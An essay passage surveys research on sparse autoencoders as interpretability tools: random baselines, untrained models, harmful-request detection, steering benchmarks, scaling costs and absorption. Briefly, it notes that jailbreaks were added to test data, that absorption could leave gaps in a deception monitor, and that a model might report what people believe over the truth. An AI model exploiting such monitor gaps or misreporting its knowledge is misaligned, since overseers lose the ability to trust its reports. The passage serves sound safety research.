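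This is possible because wrong directions can add up to the right activation. Suppose an SAE is trained on the network that stores red, green and blue as three arrows in a plane, but learns yellow (0.50, 0.87), magenta (0.50, −0.87) and cyan (−1, 0) instead. Yellow plus magenta gives (1, 0), which is the red arrow, and the other two colours work the same way. The reconstruction is perfect, but each true arrow has a similarity of only 0.5 with the nearest latent's direction. Anyone who read the latents would wrongly conclude that the network stores yellow and magenta instead of red.

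In 100 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for 1% of an activation's squared length, but the best of 3,200 random directions accounts for about 12%. Suppose you subtract the best direction's contribution and repeat this on what is left. If every pick removes 12% of the remainder, 20 picks leave 0.88²⁰, or about 8%. An SAE would do worse because it has to select all its latents in one step, but a large dictionary of wrong directions can still explain most of the variance.

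The artificial features were independent, unlike those in a real model. Korznikov and colleagues tried a separate benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents, the average true feature had a best match of 0.64 in the TopK SAE and 0.31 in the Matryoshka SAE. With 100 active latents, these rose to 0.83 and 0.38. So an SAE can recover many features under the right conditions, but you can't tell from its explained variance whether it has.

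### Partly random SAEs

For real activations, the team compared normal SAEs with SAEs that they had kept from learning fully. They used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, small models from Google and Meta, and built three handicapped versions:

- A frozen decoder keeps the random directions it started with, while the encoder learns as usual.
- A soft-frozen decoder can turn its directions a little, as long as each keeps a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
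- A frozen encoder keeps its random templates, so chance largely decides which inputs activate each latent. Only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has found meaningful features, normal SAEs should beat all three easily.

To test the labels, the researchers gave a language model each latent's label and 100 passages, half of which activated the latent, and had it predict which ones did. The best handicapped version scored 0.87 and the normal SAE 0.90. In the probing test, they picked the one latent that best separated, say, positive from negative reviews, and used it as a classifier. The best handicapped version scored 0.69 and the normal SAE 0.72. In the editing test, they changed latents so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The best handicapped version scored 0.73 and the normal SAE 0.72.

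These comparisons use the best handicapped version on each test, and no single version did that well on all of them. The results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B show how much they differed:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
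| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The handicapped versions are also less random than they sound. Labels and probing depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. In two of the three versions the encoder is trained normally, so it isn't very surprising that their latents can be labelled. The third version, whose encoder is frozen, is the harder comparison, and only about 30% of its latents had a label score above 0.7.

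The soft-frozen decoder can learn a good deal as well. Suppose a latent starts in a random direction perpendicular to a true feature. It can turn to:

0.8 × (starting direction) + 0.6 × (feature direction)

This has the required similarity of 0.8 with the start and a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. A similarity of 0.6 is too low to count as recovering the feature, but it is far above chance, since two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

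Normal training does help. Across models, layers and versions, normal SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. But the differences are small. In the probing test, where guessing scores 0.50, the frozen encoder achieved more than 60% of the normal SAE's improvement over guessing. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match almost any simple concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict against SAEs themselves, which seems right.

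### SAEs on untrained models

You can also randomise the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia research models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise with the same average and spread as the original weights. In another, they used the weights Pythia's developers saved before training. They trained a normal SAE on each model's activations and had a language model label 100 latents per SAE.

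Researchers scored each latent's label by showing a language model passages with some tokens marked and asking whether, judging by the label, the latent would fire on those tokens. In many settings, SAEs trained on models with random weights scored about as well as SAEs trained on normally trained models, and their reconstruction was often similar.

A random network has learned nothing about cats, but it still turns the token "cat" into much the same list of numbers whenever the token appears. Suppose the activations entering a layer are *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a sparse list of what the text contains and *D* holds a direction for each item. Multiplying by random weights *W* gives:

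*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The directions have changed, but the sparse list *z* is the same, so an SAE can still find a latent for "cat". Heap's team thinks this may explain the result, but they also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they did not settle which effect matters more. As a check, they gave each occurrence of a token new random numbers, so that "cat" no longer started with the same numbers each time. The label scores then fell to about chance.

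In trained models, however, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represent more abstract features, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The result shows that a high average label score isn't enough to prove that SAEs find meaningful features in trained models, though Heap and colleagues note that it doesn't imply that SAEs fail to find them.

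*The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a blog post by an interpretability researcher, instead attributes the result to weak automated labelling and predicts that labelling will improve as AI systems write more specific descriptions. They probably will, but this wouldn't solve the problem, because "cat" is already an excellent label for a latent that fires on "cat". The score would also have to reflect whether the latent stands for something the model has learned.

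Random models had lower label scores than trained models at the smallest sizes, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. This may be because larger models got larger SAEs, whose latents respond to narrower things and so are easier to label. Higher label scores in larger models would therefore be weak evidence that larger models are easier to understand.

### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs help with a task people care about, detecting when a user of Gemma 2 9B wants help with something harmful (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*). To make the task hard, the team added jailbreaks, text meant to get the model past its safeguards, to some harmful requests. It also included innocent prompts that looked harmful, such as ones that only asked the model to count the words in a harmful request.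 The team trained its detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with new jailbreaks.

The researchers expected SAEs to do best on the unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary probe uses the whole activation, so it could pick up many small coincidences in the training data, while a detector built from a few latents should pick up fewer.

Instead, the ordinary probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts, while detectors based on a single latent did worse. Detectors with five or more latents nearly matched the probe on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy than it did on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations helped but didn't close the gap. Some of the loss came from reconstruction, since probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions did slightly worse than those trained on the original activations.

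*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on a wide variety of datasets. According to the DeepMind team's summary, detectors built on SAEs rarely won, and did so mainly when many of the training labels were wrong and possibly when there were few examples. They did better on simple datasets where one latent fitted the concept well. Another team had found that SAEs were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology, but the advantage came from combining latents across a whole prompt, and Kantamneni's team showed that a better-designed probe can often do as well.

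DeepMind's team decided to do less work on SAEs, partly because of this experiment. Neel Nanda, one of the post's authors, also cited failures on other tasks and a growing list of known defects. He thought good uses for SAEs would be easier to find if they were as valuable as people had hoped. The post says SAEs are unlikely to be a game changer soon, but it doesn't call them useless.

It's not clear why the SAEs did worse. The model may have no single feature for harmful intent, so the probe has to combine many others. Or the feature may exist, but the SAE failed to isolate it.

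A commenter on the post suggested a third explanation. The model might have its own category that agrees with the human idea of harmful intent 98% of the time. An SAE that isolated this category perfectly would still do worse than a probe trained on the human category. This would be a small ontology mismatch, in a model well below human level at most things. The commenter proposed testing whether SAEs can predict what the model will do, such as refusing a request, instead of how people would classify the request.

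Nanda thought the gap counted against SAEs whatever the reason, because detecting harmful intent is an important task. The right standard depends on the purpose. A company filtering harmful requests needs the human category, but someone investigating why a model refused needs the category the model itself uses.

### Detecting and steering chosen concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on a much larger set of concepts. It used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the published labels of existing SAEs. A language model wrote passages that contained each concept, and the detection methods had to tell these from passages that didn't. The detection score is the chance that a method gives a random passage with the concept a higher value than a random passage without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

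For steering, the researchers pushed the model towards a concept while it was answering an unrelated request. Another language model rated the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the request and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

A zero on any of them makes the overall score zero, so a fluent and helpful answer that never mentions the concept earns nothing.

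| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The difference in means is the model's average activation on passages with the concept minus its average activation on passages without it. It beat the SAE on both tasks, although it takes almost no computation.

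Both SAE rows use the same SAEs. In one, the researchers picked the latent for each concept by its published label. In the other, they used 144 labelled passages per concept to find the best-fitting latent, which raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. So for many concepts, the SAE had a suitable latent, but the label was on the wrong one. Wu and colleagues partly blame automated labelling, which tends to describe single tokens and miss more abstract ideas. But counting words scored 0.914, so a latent could do well on this test without representing an abstract idea.

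Better-chosen latents did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but was even worse than the SAE at steering. So a direction can be excellent for recognising a concept even if it is nearly useless for getting the model to write about it.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that *AxBench* had underrated SAEs. They labelled latents using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They looked for latents that fired often in posts with a given tag and rarely in others, and kept at most the 50 best matches per forum. They also chose the steering strength separately for each latent. On Gemma-2-9B, steering with these latents came close to LoRA, a form of additional training that needs little compute and had scored about 0.6 on this model in *AxBench*. It matched LoRA on several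 forums, but prompting remained better.

The researchers had also filtered out latents that had little effect on the model's output. Removing this filter made only a modest difference, so latents with accurate labels mostly had the effect their labels suggested. This is good evidence that SAEs contain some latents the model uses. But the evidence comes from the best matches in each forum rather than typical latents. The method also relied on tags that people had already attached to thousands of posts, so it wouldn't help with a feature nobody has tagged.

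Jørgensen and Hansen also point out that prompting is hard to beat because developers train models to follow prompts. They regard steering through latents as controlled damage to the model and think it is more useful for research than for products. A researcher who wants to check a latent's label can learn something when steering works, even if prompting would have been an easier way to get the same behavior.

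### Searching without labelled examples

In most of these comparisons, researchers first chose a concept and collected examples of it. Defenders of SAEs, including Peng and colleagues, say this misses the purpose of SAEs, which is to find concepts nobody thought to look for.

In an early version of DeepMind's experiment, one of the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless ones included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team fixed this and several similar problems before comparing the methods. The ordinary probe therefore did well partly because the SAE had helped clean up its training data.

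But the team notes that Kantamneni's group found similar flaws without an SAE, by looking at the texts that scored highest on an ordinary probe. Researchers have compared SAEs with other detection methods, but to show that SAEs are better at discovery, they would also have to compare them with other search methods. In one exercise where people had to work out what was wrong with a model, searching its training data by meaning was a strong alternative.

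Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thinks sparse autoencoders have a different advantage: they can help when people know which concept worries them but cannot collect examples that isolate it. He and his colleagues worked with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the latents that seemed to be about gender, without needing labelled examples of gender on its own. Deleting gendered words was later found to work well too, so the task was easier than it had looked. Marks said this made him less confident that the method will work on harder cases, but he still thinks the argument for it holds.

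His other example matters more for models beyond human level. Like the AI that guards the diamond, a model might report either its best estimate of the truth or what people already believe, and examples labelled by people can't distinguish the two when the people are wrong. People will be wrong more often about subjects where the model is more accurate than they are, so probes would lose the labelled data that gives them their advantage today. An SAE could still have separate latents for the two, although researchers would have to work out which was which. Another commenter doubted that this problem would arise in practice if researchers put as much effort into collecting examples as into interpretability.

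### What a decline would look like

If SAEs get worse beyond human level, today's label scores might not show it. A model with many features that nobody can understand would still have to process words, so an SAE would still find latents for "cat" and for question marks. These latents are easy to label, even in a network with random weights, and could keep the average score high while the more important latents became impossible to understand.

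An average score across latents can also mislead because it counts rare latents as much as common ones. The DeepMind team describes an extreme case in which a few latents do all the reconstruction and the rest each fire on one pair of words. Suppose an SAE has 2,000 unreadable latents that fire on every token and 98,000 readable ones so rare that only one fires on a typical token. If readable latents score 1 and unreadable ones 0, the average is 0.98. Weighting each latent by how often it fires lowers the score to 1/2,001, or about 0.0005, because only one of the 2,001 latents active on a typical token is readable.

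The team found that, in practice, latents that fire often tend to have worse labels. They changed the training penalty so that far fewer latents fired on more than a tenth of tokens. This made reconstruction slightly worse, and they weren't sure the SAEs were better overall. They were more hopeful about Matryoshka SAEs, which seemed to reduce some known defects, but this was one of the designs that later recovered only 7–9% of the features in the artificial test.

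The gap between a normal SAE and its handicapped versions is a more useful starting point than any single score. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the handicapped versions on the same data with the same settings, several times if possible, and comparing them with the normal SAE test by test. On labels, the gap to the best handicapped version is currently about 0.03. If a stronger model's SAE still scored 0.90 but a handicapped one did too, researchers could not tell from the score whether training had found the model's features. With gaps this small, they would need many latents and repeated runs to notice a decline.

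*AxBench* tests how well SAEs detect human concepts in two ways, with latents chosen by their labels and with latents chosen using examples. Comparing the two scores helps show why detection has got worse. If only the label-based score falls, the features are still there but the labelling has got worse. If both scores fall, the SAE may no longer isolate the concept, and an ordinary probe on the same model provides a further check. If the probe still detects the concept easily, the model represents it and the SAE has missed it. If the probe also fails, the model may no longer represent the concept in a form that either method can find.

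## Can a sparse autoencoder capture what a larger model knows?

An SAE could fail on a stronger model even if all of the model's concepts were ordinary human ones. The model might contain more concepts than any dictionary that is feasible to train can hold, or it might represent them in a form that SAEs have trouble finding. Researchers had already encountered both problems in models from 2024.

### How the error falls as the dictionary grows

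Gao and colleagues trained many SAEs on GPT-4, varying the number of latents *n* and the number *k* that can be active at once. They then fitted a formula to the error that remained. With *k* at 128, it comes to roughly:

unexplained variance = 2.14 × n^(−0.22) + 0.18

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second is a floor that stays the same however many latents there are.

| Latents | Shrinking part | Explained variance |
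|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.101 | 72% |
| 16 million | 0.055 | 77% |
| 1 billion | 0.022 | 80% |
| 1 trillion | 0.005 | 82% |

The last two rows are only a rough guide because they extend the formula far beyond any dictionary the team trained, but they show how slowly the error falls as dictionaries grow. Halving the part of the error that shrinks with size takes about 23 times as many latents, and adding latents never brings the error below the floor. Doubling the number of active latents, *k*, to 256 lowers the floor slightly, from 17.7% to 16.7%.

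Gao's team had not been sure there would be a floor. They suggested that activations may contain structure other than sparse features or, in the extreme case, plain noise.

The compute needed to train an SAE grows faster than its dictionary. For GPT-4, the number of tokens an SAE needed before it stopped improving grew as *n*^0.65, where *n* is the size of the dictionary. Compute per token grows in proportion to *n*, so total compute grows as *n*^1.65, and a dictionary ten times larger takes about 45 times as much. The team pointed out that this trend must break eventually, because each latent would have too few examples to learn from.

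The team also compared models of different sizes from GPT-4's family. With *k* fixed at 32, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. If the error fell more slowly, with an exponent of 0.18 in the formula instead of 0.22, halving the shrinking part would take 47 times as many latents instead of 23. This is direct evidence that SAEs get worse as models get larger, but all of these models were GPT-4 or smaller, so the comparison can't show whether there is a turning point at human level.

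*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. It described three SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The training loss fell smoothly as compute increased, and all three SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 active latents per token. But the share of dead latents rose from 2% in the smallest SAE to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. So an eightfold increase from 4 million to 34 million latents only raised the number of working latents about fourfold, to roughly 12 million. Gao's methods for preventing dead latents later showed that much of this waste was avoidable.

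### What the 10% figure measures

Explained variance weights every part of an activation equally, although some parts affect the model's output far more than others. The substitution test accounts for this by running the model on the SAE's reconstructions.

The increase in prediction error is hard to judge on its own, so Gao and colleagues expressed it in terms of training compute. Language models predict text better when trained with more compute, and the improvement follows a smooth curve. Gao and colleagues used this curve to estimate how much compute a normally trained model would need to predict text as well as GPT-4 does with the SAE in place. For the 16-million-latent SAE, it was 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

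A model trained with 90% less compute can be only modestly worse at predicting text, because prediction error falls slowly as compute grows. Suppose the part of the error that training can remove falls as compute^(−0.05). Cutting compute to a tenth then raises that part by only 12%, since 10^0.05 is about 1.12. The 10% figure therefore doesn't mean that the SAE captured 10% of what GPT-4 knows. It also doesn't show how many of GPT-4's features the SAE captured, because a few common features may account for most of the model's ability to predict text.

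The flat curve also makes it risky to compare this figure across models, because the percentage can be lower for a stronger model even if the SAE is no worse at reconstruction. A model trained with 100 times as much compute has about 21% less removable error, so an SAE that added the same absolute amount of error would raise it by 15% instead of 12%. That corresponds to about 6% of the compute instead of 10%.

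### Rare concepts

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London and name many of the streets in them. But in their largest SAE, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the individual boroughs.

The team found that whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it appeared in the text. They checked chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and in each group the common ones had latents and the rarest did not. Larger dictionaries reached rarer concepts. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of working latents, which is about once in 12 million tokens for a dictionary with 12 million working latents.

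A concept without a latent of its own may still be in the reconstruction. If one latent stands for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State, the two together identify New York City, but someone searching the latents' labels for "New York City" would find nothing.

To see what it takes to reach rarer concepts, suppose that frequency falls in proportion to rank:

frequency of the concept at rank r = c / r

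The second most common concept appears half as often as the most common one, and the hundredth appears a hundredth as often, which is roughly the pattern word frequencies follow. If training gives latents to the most common concepts first, *N* working latents cover the *N* most common concepts. A concept ten times rarer than the rarest of these is at rank 10*N*, so the dictionary has to be ten times larger to include it. The table starts from Anthropic's 12 million working latents and uses the growth in compute that Gao's team measured on GPT-4.

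| Rarest concept reached | Working latents | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 12 million tokens | 12 million | 1 |
| Once in 120 million tokens | 120 million | about 45 |
| Once in 1.2 billion tokens | 1.2 billion | about 2,000 |

The effort would barely show in the usual scores. Suppose the model has 1.2 billion concepts in all. The 12 million most common are 1% of them, but they account for this share of all appearances:

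(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/12,000,000) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,200,000,000) = 79%

Raising the share from 79% to 100% would take 2,000 times the compute and add 99% of the concepts. If frequencies fell more steeply, for example as 1/r^1.5, reaching concepts ten times rarer would take only 4.6 times as many latents.

The SAE also needs enough examples of a concept to learn a latent for it. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens appears about 40 times in the 40 billion tokens used to train GPT-4's SAE. Researchers interested in a particular subject can get more examples by training on text about it. A virology concept that is very rare on the internet may be common in virology papers, and a small SAE trained on those papers could learn a latent for it.

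Nobody has a comparable shortcut for everything a model knows. According to OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), a full map of a frontier model's concepts may need billions or trillions of features. If a layer's activation has 10,000 entries, each latent needs 10,000 weights in the encoder and another 10,000 in the decoder, so a trillion latents would need 20,000 trillion weights. Anthropic's team thought finding all of Sonnet's features in every layer would take much more compute than training Sonnet, and concluded the field needed more efficient methods.

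### SAEs since 2024

The large SAE projects published in 2025 used smaller dictionaries than these. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an SAE for GPT-4o with 2.1 million latents, about an eighth as many as the one for GPT-4. It was trained on 136 billion tokens, more than three times as many as the GPT-4 SAE. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs that Google DeepMind trained for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion weights. The widest had about a million latents.

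Covering every layer takes a lot of storage and compute, even with modest dictionaries. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion weights in total. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that the previous version used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, one of the models the SAEs were for.

The dictionaries may have been smaller because companies put less effort into them, rather than because larger ones had stopped helping. Google DeepMind's team had already decided to do less work on SAEs. But the dictionaries were still far smaller than the billions of latents that OpenAI had in mind.

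### When one feature needs many latents

Spending more on an SAE would not solve every problem, because a model's own features may not fit the SAE's design. An SAE represents each feature as one direction with a strength, detects it by comparing the model's activation with a template, and adds the active features together.

Suppose a model stores the time of day as a point on a circle, so that 11 p.m. is close to 1 a.m. The activation is (cos θ, sin θ), where the angle θ completes one turn every 24 hours. This is one feature with two dimensions. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) notes that researchers have found circular representations in real language models, including Mistral and Llama.

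A TopK SAE that keeps only one active latent has to choose the latent whose direction is closest to the current time. If *n* latents point in evenly spaced directions, the average squared error is about π²/(3*n*²) for all but the smallest *n*. Here are the exact values, as shares of the total variance:

| Latents on the circle | Spacing | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 hours | 18% |
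| 8 | 3 hours | 5% |
| 24 | 1 hour | 0.6% |
| 100 | 14 minutes | 0.03% |

With two active latents, just four directions (right, left, up and down) could exactly rebuild any time on the clock. The autoencoder splits the clock into pieces because training pushes it to keep few latents active.

One latent would fire around 3 p.m. and another around 4 p.m., and a language model could describe each of them accurately. But none of the labels would reveal that the model represents the time of day as a single quantity. To see that, a researcher would have to notice that the 24 directions form a circle. If people had no concept of the quantity, the individual latents would probably have no obvious labels either, and it would be harder to notice that they belong together.

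The pieces also use up latents. Say the clock is active on one token in ten, and a rare concept of the same strength appears on one token in 100,000. Going from 24 to 48 latents on the clock lowers its error from 0.0057 to 0.0014. The average gain per added latent is:

0.1 × (0.0057 − 0.0014) / 24 = 0.000018

A latent for the rare concept removes an error of 1 on one token in 100,000, which lowers the average error per token by 0.00001. Training therefore reduces error more by splitting the clock into half-hours than by learning the new concept.

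Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out how far this could go. A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a curve or surface, such as the clock. In their model, the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to *i*^(−(1+α)), and the error on a feature with *n* latents falls as *n*^(−β). A large α means that features quickly become rare, and a small β means that splitting a feature into more latents keeps reducing the error for a long time.

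If β is larger than α, the number of features an SAE finds grows in step with the number of latents. If β is smaller, the number of features found grows only as:

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only five times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features, because nearly all the other latents went to the manifold.

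Whether this happens in real models is less clear. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was only about 0.05, and for some spheres the error kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. But every point on those spheres had the same strength. When the strength varied, as it seems to in real models, the SAEs stopped at about two latents per dimension, which would be four for the clock. The team considered this probably the strongest argument that manifolds are harmless. But they tested it on ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, and in the TopK example with one active latent, a change in strength scales all the errors equally and leaves the reward for splitting unchanged.

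The researchers also looked for signs of splitting in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. If thousands of latents covered one small manifold, many would point in nearly the same direction. Few did, and in the SAE the team examined more closely, the nearest neighbours of those few were all dead latents. In an SAE trained on the image classifier InceptionV1, a meaningful share of latents had a very close neighbour, but these may have been duplicates. The team left the question open.

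### Features that don't add up

The other two assumptions can also fail. A template with a threshold detects strengths above some level but can't single out a middle range. If a network stores one fact as a strength of 1 in some direction and another as a strength of 5 in the same direction, a latent that fires at 1 also fires at 5. Engels and colleagues mention "onion-like" features in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. These features don't have a direction of their own.

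Adding features together also loses information about which features belong to the same object. "A red square and a blue circle" contains the same colours and shapes as "a blue square and a red circle", so the sum of the four features is the same. A model that can tell the phrases apart must store something more, such as a separate direction for each pairing. An SAE could learn these directions, but ten colours and ten shapes would need 100 latents instead of 20, and longer combinations would need many more.

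### Splitting and absorption

Even features that fit all three assumptions don't necessarily get one latent each. In Anthropic's smallest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, one latent stood for San Francisco. The SAE with 4 million latents had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. Researchers call this feature splitting. The larger SAEs also had latents for earthquakes that had no nearby counterpart in the smallest, so enlarging the dictionary both adds new concepts and divides old ones.

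Splitting can be useful because finer labels are more informative. But the number of latents then doesn't measure how many concepts the model has, and no dictionary size is obviously right. Checking whether the model is processing San Francisco at all requires watching all eleven latents.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. It happens when a latent for a general concept stays silent on some examples because a more specific latent has taken over its job there. Suppose a model represents "city" as (1, 0) and "Paris" as (0, 1). Since Paris is a city, a passage about Paris produces the activation (1, 1). The SAE could represent it with two latents:

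(1, 1) = 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)

The penalty counts the sum of the latents, which is 2. Or the Paris latent could point halfway between the two directions, at (0.71, 0.71), and include the city part:

(1, 1) = 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71)

This reconstruction is just as good, but the penalty is only 1.41. Training a TopK SAE favours it too, because it uses one active latent instead of two. Training therefore tends to produce a "city" latent that fires for Lyon and Marseille but not for Paris. The encoder can easily do this with the template (1, −1), whose dot product is 1 with an ordinary city and 0 with Paris.

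Passages that activate the city latent would all be about cities, so the label would look right. The apostrophe latent that Cunningham's team found may be an example of absorption. It did not activate on "we'll" and "don't" because other latents detected them. Absorption would be worse in a latent for deception. If that latent did not activate on one common kind of deception because a narrower latent had absorbed it, a monitor built on the broader latent would miss that kind. A larger dictionary has more narrow latents that can absorb cases in this way, so adding latents could create more gaps.

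### The error that stays

All these failures should leave traces in the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. Engels and colleagues studied this error in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 2 to 9 billion weights. They looked for a fixed table of weights *B* that predicts the error from the original activation:

x − x̂ ≈ Bx

*B* explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was even more predictable, with a similar method explaining 70–95% of its variation. One might expect the error to be hard to predict if the SAE had simply missed thousands of unrelated rare features. Larger SAEs also had trouble with mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

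A fixed table can predict some kinds of SAE error much better than others. If an SAE always ignores the third entry of an activation, the error is that entry, and *B* can simply copy it. If the SAE instead rounds the position of a clock hand to the nearest of 24 latents, the error switches direction many times as the hand goes round, and the best possible *B* explains less than 1% of it.

In the middle layers, with the number of active latents fixed, the predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, which suggests that it contained features the smaller SAEs hadn't learned. The unpredictable part stayed about the same size across dictionaries of very different widths. When the team trained new SAEs on each part separately, the one for the unpredictable part reconstructed worse and had less interpretable latents. But that part damaged the model's predictions in proportion to its size, so it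 isn't just noise with no effect on the model's output.

This fits the floor in Gao's formula, and it means that spending more money is unlikely to solve the problem by itself. The rounding error in the clock example can't be the whole explanation, because it would shrink as the clock got more latents. The team tried searching for the best active latents for each activation instead of choosing them in a single step, but this barely reduced the unpredictable part. Using the output of SAEs from earlier layers helped more. So some of what an SAE misses at one layer may be easier to find by looking at several layers together.

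### Reasoning across layers and tokens

A model can spread one feature over several layers, and SAEs trained on each layer separately may then find fragments of it or several copies. Gemma Scope 2 includes crosscoders, which are trained on four layers at once, and cross-layer transcoders, which cover all the layers and reconstruct what one type of component computes. McDougall and colleagues note that the number of weights in a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers, so going from 4 layers to 60 multiplies it by 225. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion weights.

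Many current models write thousands of tokens of intermediate steps before they answer, but a standard SAE analyses one activation at a time, at one token and one layer. If a model writes 20,000 tokens and each activates 64 latents, there are 1.28 million active latents to read at a single layer. The model might reach a conclusion at token 15,000 by combining a result from token 300 with an exception from token 9,000. Even if every latent were labelled correctly, a reader couldn't reconstruct that argument from a list of the latents active at token 15,000.

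SAEs may also be poorly trained for such text. Gao's team trained theirs on passages of only 64 tokens, where a feature such as "this contradicts an assumption made ten pages ago" can never appear. Engels and colleagues left the first 200 tokens of every passage out of their tests, because earlier work on Gemma had found those tokens easier for SAEs to reconstruct. Training on longer texts would be a straightforward improvement, given more compute. Tracing an argument from one token to another requires a method that also describes how the model moves information between them.

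### Decomposing the weights

Since many of these problems come from describing activations as lists of latents, some researchers want to break up the model's weights instead. The weights *W* of a layer, or of the whole network, become a sum of simpler parts:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₘ

The search is for parts of which only a few matter for any given input. A researcher tests this by removing the other parts and checking that the output stays almost the same. Each part is then a candidate for one operation the network performs, whereas a latent is a candidate for one thing the network represents.

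The clock shows why this could help. Suppose part of a network works out what time it will be in an hour. It has to turn the circle by 15 degrees:

new activation = R × old activation

Here *R* is a table of four numbers. An SAE with 24 latents on the clock would break this operation into 24 separate rules, such as "3 p.m. leads to 4 p.m." A successful decomposition of the weights could show the rotation, so a reader would have one thing to understand instead of 24. The parts of the decomposition also have to add up to the original weights, so nothing is left out, although some parts may still be hard to understand.

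If the method lets every part be as large as the network, 1,000 parts take 1,000 times as much memory as the network, so researchers have to restrict the parts to simple forms. Rare concepts remain a problem, because researchers can only find out what a part does if their data includes inputs that use it. They also still have to label each part in words.

### Where human level comes in

These problems all appear before models reach human level. GPT-4's SAE had a floor, and Claude 3 Sonnet's lacked features for some London boroughs, which people understand. Larger dictionaries and better data would recover many more concepts, but would not remove the floor and could make splitting and absorption worse. If these were the only problems, we would expect SAEs to cover less and less of a model as it learned more, with no sudden change when it overtook people.

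Some SAE failures could be harder to repair in models beyond human level. Experts who know a rare concept can collect texts about it to train the SAE on. They can also recognise that separate latents for 3 p.m. and 4 p.m. both represent times of day. Researchers can't do either in the same way for a concept that people lack, but they could still collect difficult problems and look for latents that become active when the model solves them.

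A concept unknown to people can still be common inside a model. A system that predicts protein shapes might use the same unfamiliar feature on almost every protein it processes. An SAE with a small dictionary could then find that feature far more easily than it could find a general language model's knowledge of one London borough.

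## Do models become easier or harder to read as they improve?

Olah's curve predicts that models get easier to read as they approach human level and harder to read after they pass it. Checking this requires running the same test on models of different strength. Researchers have come closest to doing so with image models, where ordinary people can be the judges. For language models, published estimates of the share of neurons that are readable have gone from under 2% to about 90%, mostly because researchers changed how they judge readability.

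### Image models

*Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested 80 features from each of nine image models. Participants looked at images that strongly activated a feature and images that barely did, then chose which of two new images would also activate it. None of the newer models was easier to read than InceptionV1, the 2014 network in which Olah had seen readability improve.

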